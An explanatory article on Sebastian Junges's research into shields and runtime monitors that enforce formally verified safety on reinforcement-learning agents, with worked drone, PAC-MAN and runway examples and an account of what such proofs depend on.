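# Sebastian Junges on the limits of formal guarantees for learning agents

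## What a shield is and what it guarantees

Sebastian Junges is a computer scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. He works on probabilistic verification, which uses algorithms to prove statements about systems that involve chance, such as "this drone hits a building with probability at most 5%". Some of his work is on shields, which block unsafe actions by software agents that learn by trial and error, while the agents run. A shield comes with a mathematical proof, and since 2016 Junges and his co-authors have studied how much such a proof covers.

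Junges received his doctorate from RWTH Aachen University in 2020, was a postdoc in Sanjit Seshia's group at the University of California, Berkeley, for about a year and a half, and has been an assistant professor at Radboud since September 2021. He is also a core developer of Storm, an open-source model checker, which is a program that checks whether a model of a system satisfies a formally stated property. Junges calls most of his research "model-based" on his web page. Nearly all of his papers have co-authors, so the positions in them are shared with them, and a reader can rarely tell which part is his own.

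### Why a penalty is not enough

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it learns a policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action. The usual mathematical model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and, for each action in a state, the probabilities of the next states. For a delivery drone, the states might be the cells of a map, and the actions might be moves north, east, south and west. The probabilities would describe how the wind affects each move.

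Nothing in this arrangement ensures that the agent acts safely. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that Junges co-wrote for Communications of the ACM, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trace the problem first to exploration. The agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them do harm. They accept that subtracting reward for unsafe actions can make an agent safer, but this doesn't guarantee safety, even after training, when the agent follows the best policy it has found.

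An agent trained with a penalty weighs it against the rewards it can gain. Suppose a crash loses the agent 10 points and a shortcut carries a 5% chance of a crash. The shortcut then loses half a point on average, and the policy with the highest expected reward takes it if it gains more than that. A larger penalty makes the shortcut less attractive, but the outcome still depends on how accurately the agent has learned the risk, and it learns about crashes largely by crashing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on the technique, describes the same difficulty even with a shield in place. If the trainer punishes the agent each time the shield corrects it, the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

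### What a shield does

A shield keeps safety separate from the reward. Its designers supply a model of the environment, typically an MDP, and a specification, which formally states what must never happen or may happen only with a stated probability. An algorithm then uses these to work out, usually before training starts, which actions are acceptable in each state. The specification is independent of the agent's task. For example, it can forbid a delivery drone from crashing into a building without requiring that the package arrive. The model can also omit anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination.

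The shield needs no access to the inside of the agent. This matters when the policy is a neural network, because the proof has to cover only the shield and the model, not the network. The proof holds however well or badly the agent was trained. But the guarantee applies only inside the model, so the shield cannot block a danger that the designers left out of it.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, and the agent picks the one it rates best. This is simple to set up with learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, and harder with others. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. It is generally easy to attach, and Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it works even on an agent that has finished training.

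Overwriting actions can disrupt learning, though. If the agent proposes east and the shield substitutes north, a naive training program will credit east with the reward for north. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield executed. They also suggest substituting an action close to the agent's original choice, or the next-best action if the learning algorithm ranks its options, so that the shield slows exploration less.

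### Computing an absolute shield

The strongest guarantee a shield can provide is absolute safety, which means the agent never reaches a bad state, whatever the modelled environment does. To compute such a shield, Könighofer and colleagues drop the probabilities from the MDP and treat the environment as an opponent. The agent picks an action, and the opponent then picks any possible outcome of that action, however unlikely. The agent wins this two-player game if it stays out of the bad states forever.

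The algorithm solves this game backwards. It starts with the set *D* of bad states and adds every state where, whatever action the agent takes, the opponent has a reply that leads into *D*. Once *D* has grown, more states may meet this condition, so the algorithm repeats the search until it finds no new states. With finitely many states it always stops, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the game graph.

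The states outside the final *D* form the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can still keep to the specification. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region.

Every state in the winning region has at least one action whose outcomes all stay in the region, since otherwise the algorithm would have added the state to *D*. So the shield always has an action to allow, and every action it allows keeps the agent in the region, which contains no bad states. An agent that starts in the winning region therefore never reaches a bad state, during training or afterwards. If the agent starts outside the region, no shield can guarantee this, and the survey's practical advice is to lower the safety requirement if possible.

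The shield is also as permissive as possible, meaning that it restricts an agent's safe behaviour as little as it can. It blocks an action only if at least one outcome would let the opponent force a bad state. It therefore never interferes with an agent that already satisfies the specification against every opponent.

A shield is computed by working backwards from unsafe states, so it acts early. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second, the outflow can fall to zero, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to 6 litres can therefore come in before an opened valve can close again, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

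### The drone in cell 4A

The survey's running example is a drone that delivers packages across a grid, with numbered columns and lettered rows. Buildings stand in cells 5A and 5B. A southwest wind may divert any move to the northeast. Cell 4A is the free cell just west of the building in 5A, and the survey's diagram gives the drone two moves from there:

- East takes the drone into 5A, or into 5B if the wind diverts it. It hits a building either way.
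- North takes the drone to 4B, which is free, or into the building at 5B if the wind diverts it.

If the probability of a diversion is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, the risk of moving east is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1. The risk of moving north, counting only the next step, is 0.05.

The difference between these two numbers has no effect on an absolute shield. The opponent can cause a crash after either move, so the algorithm adds 4A to the dangerous states in its first search. A drone in 3A that moves east ends up in 4A, or in 4B if the wind diverts it. Because 4A is now dangerous, the shield blocks that move too, although 4A itself is an empty cell. If 3B or 4B also turns out to be dangerous, moving north from 3A is unsafe as well, and the algorithm adds 3A to the set.

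Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, which Junges co-wrote, that a shield that guarantees absolute safety blocks every action that could later lead to a bad state, even with a tiny probability, and may therefore block most of what an agent could do. In some environments the winning region is empty. For example, a drone that shares the air with erratic traffic may be unable to rule out every collision.

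The alternative is to keep the probabilities and accept a little risk. For each action, the algorithm computes the probability of reaching a bad state within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, assuming the agent acts as safely as it can afterwards. The shield allows the action if that probability is at most a chosen threshold. The horizon has to be finite because something with a small chance of happening at every step will eventually happen, which would make the calculation nearly as strict as the absolute one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest using the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery as the horizon.

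For the move north from 4A, the risk is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (the lowest risk from 4B over the remaining steps).

With a horizon of one step, the second term is zero and the risk is exactly 0.05, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits the move. With a longer horizon, the shield still permits it if the drone can get away from 4B without further risk. The shield still blocks the move east, which has a risk of 1.

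At a threshold of 0.03 neither move qualifies, so the shield needs a fallback. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) explain in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that a pre-shield in their shield-building tool, Tempest, then allows the least risky action, which here is north. The survey also mentions a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, and Heck and colleagues show that it does not bound the risk of the whole run.

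### Two demonstrations

Könighofer and colleagues tested both types of shield on simulated drones in grid worlds. They trained the agents with a version of a standard RL algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and left its settings at their defaults. They used Tempest, which runs on top of Storm, to compute the shields, all of which were pre-shields.

In the first experiment, the learning agent had to deliver a package without hitting a building or a second drone on the grid. The shield's model treated the second drone as an adversary that tries to collide with the agent. The agent gained reward for reaching the target and lost some for a safety violation and a little for every step. The experiment compared an agent with an absolute shield to one without, with results averaged over five runs.

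The shielded agent never violated the specification, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually learned from the penalty to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward, but only after accumulating many violations (the plot's scale runs to 1,500). These collisions were simulated, so they did no damage.

The faster learning in this experiment is weak evidence that shields speed up learning in general. The hard part of the task, as the authors say, was avoiding the other drone, and the shield did that from the first step, using a model that the unshielded agent lacked. Where such a model exists, this advantage is a good reason to use it. According to the survey, however, shields can also slow learning, since an agent may learn something useful from visiting unsafe states.

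In the second experiment, a drone had to deliver a package without crashing into a building, and the danger came from the wind. Each cell had its own wind direction, and the wind had a 5% probability of displacing the drone that way. The experiment used a horizon of 20 steps and compared three shields, with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05, to an agent with no shield.

| Shield | Path the agent learned | Reward |
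|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings | Lower than with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 |
| Threshold 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, at a slightly larger distance | Highest, and the agent learned faster |
| Threshold 0 | The longest, all the way around the building | Lower final reward |

Violations during training fell as the threshold fell. But the agents allowed a small risk earned more reward than both the agent with no limit on risk and the agent allowed no risk.

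If a single gust would put the drone into a building, the move carries a risk of at least 0.05, so the shield with a threshold of 0.03 blocks it. If a crash would take two gusts in a row, the risk is about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the same shield allows the move. The drone can therefore fly between the buildings if it keeps its distance from them. A shield with a threshold of 0 also blocks moves that risk a two-gust crash, which would explain why the drone takes the long way round.

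For this drone, the zero threshold measurably reduced its freedom, and allowing a small risk restored most of it. It is hard to tell from one grid with one wind pattern how far this result generalizes. Shields have had few trials outside such settings. Pranger and Könighofer report that RL researchers still make little use of them, and attribute much of this to practical obstacles. Until their 2026 software, users had to connect Tempest to their training programs by hand and write the model of the environment in a specialist language that few of them know. The new software removes the need to connect Tempest by hand, and it generates the model automatically for a family of small grid worlds. Somebody still has to build the model for any other environment.

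## Large models and hidden states, 2016 to 2023

An algorithm that has a model still has to search it, and models grow quickly. A drone on a grid of 100 cells has 100 possible positions. If four other objects move on the same grid, each of the five can be in any cell, so there are 100⁵, or ten billion, joint positions. A sixth object would multiply that by 100 again. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects, which computer scientists call state-space explosion. Yes-or-no features cause it too. Tracking whether the drone has delivered each of 30 packages multiplies the number of states by 2³⁰, about a billion. The algorithm for absolute shields runs in time proportional to the size of the game graph, but that is little help if the graph has ten billion nodes.

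### Sets of safe policies

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015; conference version 2016), Junges, Jansen and colleagues considered a robot that has to cross a room using little fuel and without bumping into a janitor who moves at random. Fuel use depends on the floor surface, and the robot learns how much each surface requires only by driving. In this example, the specification limits the probability of a collision over the whole run to 10%.

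Before the robot moves, the method computes a set of allowed actions for each state, so that any policy that keeps to them meets the limit. The robot can then learn by trial and error within those sets. Ideally the sets would allow every safe policy, but safe choices can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, the limit is 30%, and the agent chooses between actions *a* and *b* in one state and between *c* and *d* in another. Choosing *a* and *c* gives a 36% risk, while every other combination is within the limit. The method must therefore forbid *a* or *c*, although each belongs to some safe policy.

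Junges and colleagues proved that the number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states. They took this as a strong sign that describing all the safe policies exactly is infeasible, so their method works in rounds. A solver finds one collection of allowed actions, the robot learns the lowest-cost policy within it, and the solver then looks for a collection that contains something new. Given enough rounds, this finds the lowest-cost safe policy. But the rounds soon became slow, even though the test models had only 455 to 1,495 states. In the largest model, computing seven collections took almost 90 times as long as computing the first, and the best policy by then still had a cost of 78.2, compared with an optimum of 72.9.

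### The delta rule

Junges co-wrote *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), which handled much larger models with a rule that takes less computation but does not bound the total risk of a run. Its main test was the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts.

The method starts by learning how the ghosts move. It counts how often a ghost takes each turn in small mazes, depending on roughly where the player is, and converts the counts into probabilities. It then builds an MDP that contains only what matters for safety: the positions of the player and the ghosts, and whose turn it is. The model omits the dots because they affect the score but not the danger. Each dot is either there or not, so including it would double the number of states. In one classic maze, leaving out the dots shrinks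 the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹².

A model checker then computes each action's risk of capture, as it would for a shield with a fixed threshold. The shield compares this with the risk of the safest action in the same state, and allows the action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the safest action has a risk of 0.02. An action with a risk of 0.04 passes, because 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.05, because 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, which is more than 0.02. If δ is 1, only the safest actions remain, and if δ is 0, the shield blocks nothing.

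Because the rule is relative, the safest action always passes, so the agent always has an action it can take. A fixed threshold can leave it with none, as happened to the drone in cell 4A at a threshold of 0.03. But the relative rule tolerates more risk as the situation gets worse. If the safest action has a risk of 0.4, a δ of 0.5 also allows an action with a risk of 0.8.

Even 10¹² states are too many to check at once, so Jansen and colleagues computed the shield one state at a time and looked only ten steps ahead. The player and the ghosts can reach relatively few states in ten steps, and distant ghosts can be ignored. This left many separate models of about a million states each. The team also calculated the risk from each ghost separately and then combined the results, which can understate the danger. If ghosts approach from both ends of a corridor, the player could escape either one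 alone by running the other way, but not both.

The learning agent played 300 training games in each maze, with and without a shield.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 | 18 minutes |
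| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 | 5.5 hours |

The shield raised the average score in every maze, but the shielded player rarely beat three ghosts and never beat four. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the ghosts from encircling the player. Calculating each ghost's risk separately may also have contributed to the losses. The unshielded scores are a weak baseline, since the agent's only inputs were the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away.

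In another experiment, a simulated robot forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without colliding with other forklifts in narrow corridors. The team shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The forklift completed 16% of its runs with no shield, 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more crossings had little further effect, so designers who know where the danger is can save a lot of computation.

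Könighofer and colleagues cite this work for their claim that shields can handle environments with billions of states, and add that real applications may need far more. Reaching billions depends on the structure of the problem. A collision within ten steps involves only nearby objects, so the model can be split into small pieces. The model would be harder to split for a danger that builds up over thousands of steps or involves many objects at once. On the grid of 100 cells, five more moving objects raise the number of states from ten billion to 10²⁰, far beyond the size claimed for shields.

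### When the agent cannot see the state

All these shields require the exact state. A real robot may have only a noisy position sensor or a limited field of view. The standard model for this is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations rather than the state itself.

A shield for a POMDP has to track the set of states the agent might be in. After each action, it collects every state the action could have led to from any state in the set, then removes those that do not match the new observation. Junges, Jansen and Seshia explain in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) that the shield's decisions depend only on this set, not on the exact probabilities. Suppose a robot might be in cell A or cell B, and moving east is harmless from A but leads into a trap from B. If the specification forbids traps absolutely, the shield must block the move even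 if the probability of B is one in a million.

The winning region therefore consists of sets of states, and there are far more sets than states. If *n* states produce the same observation, they form 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets. One of the paper's test mazes has 65 states but about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ sets.

Deciding whether the agent can win from a given set is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can decide this in exponential time by treating each set as a single state of an ordinary MDP and searching that MDP. Every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case, because every problem solvable in exponential time translates efficiently into this one, and some of those problems provably need that long. Better software can still do well on particular models.

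Accepting a small risk makes the problem even harder. The shield would then have to distinguish a 1% chance of being in cell B from a 2% chance, and there are infinitely many such distributions. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that planning with these probabilities over an unlimited number of steps is undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every POMDP. Roughly, the probabilities can encode the steps of any computer program, so an algorithm that solved every POMDP could also determine whether any program ever stops, which is impossible. Designers can relax an absolute guarantee to a probabilistic one and still compute the shield when the system is fully observed, but in general they cannot when states are hidden and there is no time limit.

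### Finding part of the winning region

Junges, Jansen and Seshia cope with the number of sets by looking for simple policies first. They build on the work of Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, who observed in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) that a policy with little memory is often enough in practice. A policy with no memory chooses its action from the current observation alone. To find one, their method uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values of yes-or-no variables satisfying a list of constraints. The variables represent which actions the policy takes after each observation and which states it can reach. The constraints require that the policy never reaches a bad state and always has a path to a goal. The goal requirement keeps the agent out of dead ends as well as traps.

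Some situations require memory. In a small example maze from Junges and colleagues, three identical-looking corridors lead south from a passage. The middle one ends at the goal and the outer two end in traps. A robot in an outer corridor has to go north, along the passage, and then south down the middle corridor. A policy without memory cannot do this because the observation is the same in all three corridors, but the robot must go north in the outer two and south in the middle one.

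Their method solves the maze in two rounds. In the first, the solver finds a policy that wins from either end of the passage. The method then adds this policy to the model as a shortcut, an extra action that leads straight to the goal from any state where the policy wins. In the second round, a robot in an outer corridor only has to go north and take the shortcut.

Each round enlarges the winning region, and the method stops when the solver finds nothing new. Everything it has found is winning, so the shield is sound. But the method may miss sets from which winning requires a more complicated use of memory, and the shield then forbids some safe actions. Adding memory to the model can fix this, but it causes the same exponential growth.

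The tests covered twelve models with 37 to 13,021 states, on a single laptop core with a 15-minute limit. The new method finished on all twelve, and its slowest run took 753 seconds, on a model with 816 states and about 7.7 × 10²⁵ sets. Ordinary model checking of all the sets, which is guaranteed to find the whole winning region, finished on only three. Junges and colleagues report that their method's regions matched the largest possible ones in these tests. We have too few complete results for comparison to judge easily how often such a shield would forbid safe actions elsewhere.

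Stopping the method early saves time but restricts the agent more. In the maze with 65 states, the solver found a policy for the starting position in under a second, along with a region of about 4.5 × 10⁹ sets. Running the method to the end took 30 seconds and gave a region more than 80,000 times larger.

### Training with hidden states

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues combined these shields with deep RL, in which the policy is a neural network. They trained agents with five standard algorithms (DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE) in six small grid worlds from the earlier tests. In one, a rover has to cross the grid without running out of fuel. In others, a robot has to evade, avoid or intercept other robots, collect rocks that may be dangerous, or get through a maze of traps with almost no information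 about its position. Computing each shield took 2 to 167 seconds.

The table gives the average number of violations across the six worlds for agents that trained with REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
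| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the switch-off experiments, the agent trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes. Carr and colleagues then either removed the shield at once or slowly reduced the probability of applying it to zero, so that the agent met the penalties for unsafe actions gradually. They write in their abstract that agents remain safe after learning with a shield, but the table shows otherwise, and later in the paper they acknowledge that a gradual switch-off cannot prevent all violations. A gradual switch-off may be good enough if the bad states are merely inconvenient, but not if a single violation is unacceptable.

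Carr and colleagues gave some unshielded agents the set of possible states as an extra input, which helped them learn but did not make them safe. In the trap maze, one unshielded agent received the shield's list of safe actions as an input but did not have to obey it. It still did much worse than a shielded agent that had only the raw observations.

The shield needs a list of which transitions in the model are possible, but not their probabilities or the rewards. If the specification only forbids bad states, the list must include every transition that can happen. It may also include some that never do, which can only make the shield more cautious. If the specification also includes a goal, the list must be exactly right, since the only route to the goal might otherwise depend on a transition that doesn't exist. According to Carr and colleagues, the same hard guarantee is generally impossible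 with less knowledge than this.

The shield's effect on performance varied. In the trap maze, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield and reached the goal after about 47 with one. In the world where the robot evades a faster one, a random agent reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and only 8% with one, because a shield keeps the agent safe but does not steer it towards the goal. When the rover had very few steps per episode, the unshielded agent did better by risking running out of fuel, which the shield forbids.

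### Splitting the model

The POMDPs in these experiments had a few thousand states at most. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) handled larger ones by splitting a POMDP into smaller models and applying the SAT method of Junges, Jansen and Seshia to each.

On a grid with four rooms, for example, the method begins with the room that contains the goal and computes a winning region for it. The places where a robot can safely enter that room then serve as goals for the neighbouring rooms. The method works outwards until nothing changes, and Sheng, Parker and Feng proved that the regions together form a winning region for the whole grid. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu also divide a POMDP into connected parts, and compute the shields in parallel. They report that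 this is faster and preserves the shield's properties.

The largest model that Sheng and colleagues tested, a 9 × 9 grid with six rocks, had 1.2 million states. The divided method succeeded on it, while the undivided method reached the one-hour time limit. The undivided method also ran out of time on a rover model with only 1,081 states, although it had earlier solved a model with 13,021 states in under 15 minutes. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to a POMDP's difficulty.

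Splitting the model can make the shield stricter, because a room-by-room calculation can miss a safe route that leaves a room and returns to it. Designers also need to know the problem well enough to divide the model sensibly. In the largest model, the planner earned an average return of 540 with the better of the two divided shields, compared with 1,008 with no shield. On an 8 × 8 grid with four rocks, it earned slightly more with that shield than without one. None of the shielded runs entered an unsafe state, while the unshielded planner did so about twice per run in the largest model.

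The planner in these experiments works with a sample of the states the agent might be in. If the sample omits an unlikely state, the shield may allow an action that is unsafe there. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for one of their two ways of applying the shield, and rely on a large enough sample to keep the agent safe.

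## What a proof inherits from its model and its specification, 2021 to 2026

Better algorithms make a shield easier to compute but do not make its model accurate, as Könighofer and colleagues caution in their survey. As with any formal method, the designers have to understand the problem and state it properly, and the shield is correct only if the model is correct.

They mention two ways this can go wrong. In one, the model marks a dangerous state as harmless. Suppose a crane now stands in cell 3B of the drone's grid, but the map is too old to show it. Because 3B is not among the bad states, the algorithm also fails to identify the cells from which the wind could push the drone into the crane. The shield therefore allows the fatal move, although every step of the proof is valid.

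In the other, a vision system misclassifies an object. A shield can ensure that the drone never enters a state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that the camera software recognises what is in front of it. If the software mistakes a second drone for a cloud, the shield looks up the wrong state and allows any action that is safe in that state. The model may be perfectly accurate, because the error is in how the software matches the camera image to a state in the model.

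The survey ends with four open questions: how to obtain a reliable world model, how to maintain guarantees in an uncertain and changing world, how to give meaningful probabilistic guarantees, and whether designers can explain shields in ways that increase people's trust.

### Runtime monitors

Junges had been working on how to handle a changing world for some years before the survey. On his web page *Runtime Assurance and Enforcement*, he writes that verification at design time may require too many resources, or may "make assumptions on the environment that later are not valid". Sensors break, software has errors, and a system can end up in conditions it was not built for. He proposes checking the system while it runs, with a shield or a runtime monitor. A monitor only watches and warns of danger, and the warning typically triggers a fixed response, such as stopping the car.

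A monitor usually observes sensor readings, not the state itself. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, illustrate this with a car that may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. Its sensor cannot distinguish ice from being off the road. After the readings "dry, icy", their model gives a 10% risk that the car has left the road. The readings "dry, icy, icy" have a total probability of 22/40 in the model, of which 13/40 comes from paths that end off the road, so the risk is 13/22, or 59%. With an alarm threshold of 25%, the monitor should raise the alarm after the second icy reading but not after the first.

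Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, studied systems in which some transition probabilities are unknown. In their main example, a plane is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The plane's perception software reports the vehicle's position with errors of known probability, but there is too little data to estimate how likely the driver is to cross. The monitor therefore accounts for every way the driver might behave and reports the highest risk consistent with the readings. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, credits a challenge problem from Boeing as the inspiration for the example.

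The standard technique, called filtering, updates an estimate of the current state after each reading. The estimate is a single probability distribution over the states if all the probabilities are known, but the monitor has to track a set of distributions if the driver's choices have no probabilities. Junges and colleagues proved that a model with 2*n* + 1 states can require 2*ⁿ* distributions, so a model with 41 states can require more than a million. The monitor also cannot safely save memory by ignoring unlikely states, because a later reading may fit only an ignored state, and there is then no limit on how wrong the risk estimate can be.

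Their alternative goes back to the full sequence of readings each time. It makes one copy of the model per reading and sends every path that contradicts a reading back to the start, which in effect discards it. A model checker then computes the highest probability of ending in danger. This takes polynomial time, which avoids the exponential growth, but memory use still increases with the number of readings.

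In the tests, each method had one second to process a reading. On an airport model with 41,820 states, filtering failed on all 50 test sequences within the first 100 readings. The faster version of the new method processed all 50 sequences up to 500 readings. Filtering did better on a much larger model of two robots, with 377,101 states, because few distributions were possible at any time.

Computing the risk of one sequence is therefore tractable, but checking a monitor in advance against every possible sequence is harder. Van der Maas and Junges build monitors as small automata that need little computation to run, and verify that each one raises the alarm on exactly the dangerous sequences up to a fixed length. They proved that this check is coNP-complete, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist, but their prototype still verified monitors on as many as 10²² sequences.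 When they built monitors using tests on up to 100,000 sampled sequences instead of verification, the monitors missed dangerous sequences in 6 of 38 cases.

Junges's project *Furore*, which the Dutch research funder NWO supports from 2024 to 2028, also aims to find all the sequences of events that should count as dangerous, given a model with known probabilities. The project's public summary compares a monitor for such sequences to the lights on a car's dashboard.

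Like shields, these monitors depend on a model, but theirs must describe the sensors as well as the world. If the model treats a broken sensor as accurate, the computed risk will be wrong. A monitor can therefore detect when some design-time assumptions fail, but mostly those whose failure the designers included in the model.

Junges has also worked with Torfah on black-box monitors, which do not use such a model and instead learn directly from data which observations tend to precede a violation. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), Skurka, Junges and colleagues, including Torfah, point out that these methods typically need a lot of data and are often inaccurate, because they use no knowledge of the system's structure.

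Skurka and colleagues propose a compromise in which the monitor uses a model learned from simulations. The designers supply the states and the possible transitions, for example from the laws of physics, and the algorithm learns a range for each transition's probability. The monitor then reports the highest risk consistent with these ranges. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, it never reports less risk than an ideal monitor with the same readings. In their experiments, these monitors were safer and more accurate than black-box monitors trained on the same amount of data.

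### Learning the probabilities for a shield

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use ranges of this kind in a shield. They learn the ranges before training by trying every action in every state of a simulator many times. If the wind diverts a drone on 50 of 1,000 moves, the best single estimate is 5%, but a standard 95% range is about 3.7% to 6.5%. The shield assumes the worst values in the ranges.

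They proved that if the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows keeps the risk of a violation within the chosen limit in the real environment. The guarantee therefore depends on how confident the designers can be in the ranges, which was 95% in the experiments.

Sampling alone cannot show that something is impossible. Even if the wind has never diverted the drone in 1,000 tries, it may do so on the next. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore need one of two assumptions. Either the designers know the transition graph, which lists the transitions that can happen, or they know a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 5% and the outcomes seen so far have a combined probability of at least 96%, no other outcome is possible, because at most 4% is left.

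The rarer the events, the more tries this takes. In a grid of 100 cells with four moves in each, a move may have had the same outcome every time. By their formula, ruling out another outcome at 95% confidence for the whole model takes 279 tries of that move if the smallest probability an outcome can have is 5%. If it is 0.1%, that rises to about 14,300 tries, or 5.7 million for all 400 moves. The smallest probability has to come from the designers' knowledge, since no amount of sampling can establish it.

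In tests on three simulated environments, including a version of PAC-MAN, shields built from single estimates often broke the safety limit when data were scarce. Shields built from ranges stayed within it, but their agents earned less reward, and with very few samples the algorithm could not construct a shield. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, too few to measure a small risk, so the theorem is better evidence of safety than the tests.

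A simulator that can start in any state is often unavailable. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the agent collects the data while it trains, and the algorithm normally recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The designers have to supply the transition graph. Only one of the two methods for computing probability ranges gives a stated confidence after a finite amount of data, although the ranges from both approach the true probabilities as the data accumulate. Skurka and colleagues adapted the other method for their monitors.

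A cautious shield learned during training blocks actions it has little data about, so the agent never learns whether they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. The agent can therefore violate the specification during training even if every range is correct.

The table shows the agents' policies at the end of training in one of the test environments, where an agent collects rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it.

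| Shield | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned ranges without a stated confidence | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Learned ranges with a stated confidence | −2.56 | 0% |

All three shields made the agent far safer, but with learned probabilities it earned less than half the reward it earned with the true ones. The ranges with a stated confidence were so wide that the agent lost reward overall.

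Neither paper's method learns which states are bad. Sampling can show how often the wind pushes the drone into cell 3B, but the designers still have to mark 3B as dangerous. Learned probabilities therefore don't help with the missing crane.

### Allowing for errors in perception

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy for the misclassified object. Its example is a plane that steers along a taxiway using a camera and a neural network that estimates the plane's position. The method replaces the network's single estimate with a set of possible positions. A statistical technique called conformal prediction calibrates the size of the set on images with known positions, so that the set contains the true position with a chosen probability, say 95%.

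The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable from every position in the set. Shields for POMDPs also work with a set of possible states, but they need a model of the possible sensor readings in each state. Conformal prediction avoids having to model how a camera produces images, which would be very hard.

The guarantee covers one decision at a time. With 95% probability, an action the shield allows carries no more than the accepted risk, provided the plane perceives its position perfectly from then on. Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole run to future work. If the errors were independent, the set would contain the true position at all of 100 steps with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Many of these errors would do no harm, but the single-step guarantee does not determine how many.

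The calibration images also have to be typical of those the plane will encounter in use, but the shield changes where the plane goes and therefore changes those images. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield on and calibrating again. In their case study, the shield could make unsafe states less likely than a shield that assumed perfect perception did.

### What a specification can express

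Even with an accurate model and perfect perception, a proof covers only what the specification states. Shields typically enforce what computer scientists call safety properties, whose violations always show in a finite run. "The drone never collides" is one, because a record of the flight up to a collision proves the violation, whatever happens later.

"The drone arrives within 30 minutes" is also a safety property in this sense, since after 30 minutes anyone can check whether it has arrived. To enforce it, the designers add a clock to the state. On a grid of 100 cells with one-minute steps, this gives about 3,100 combinations of position and time. The bad states are those where time has run out and the drone has not arrived. The resulting shield intervenes only when the drone has no time to spare, and then forces it towards its destination.

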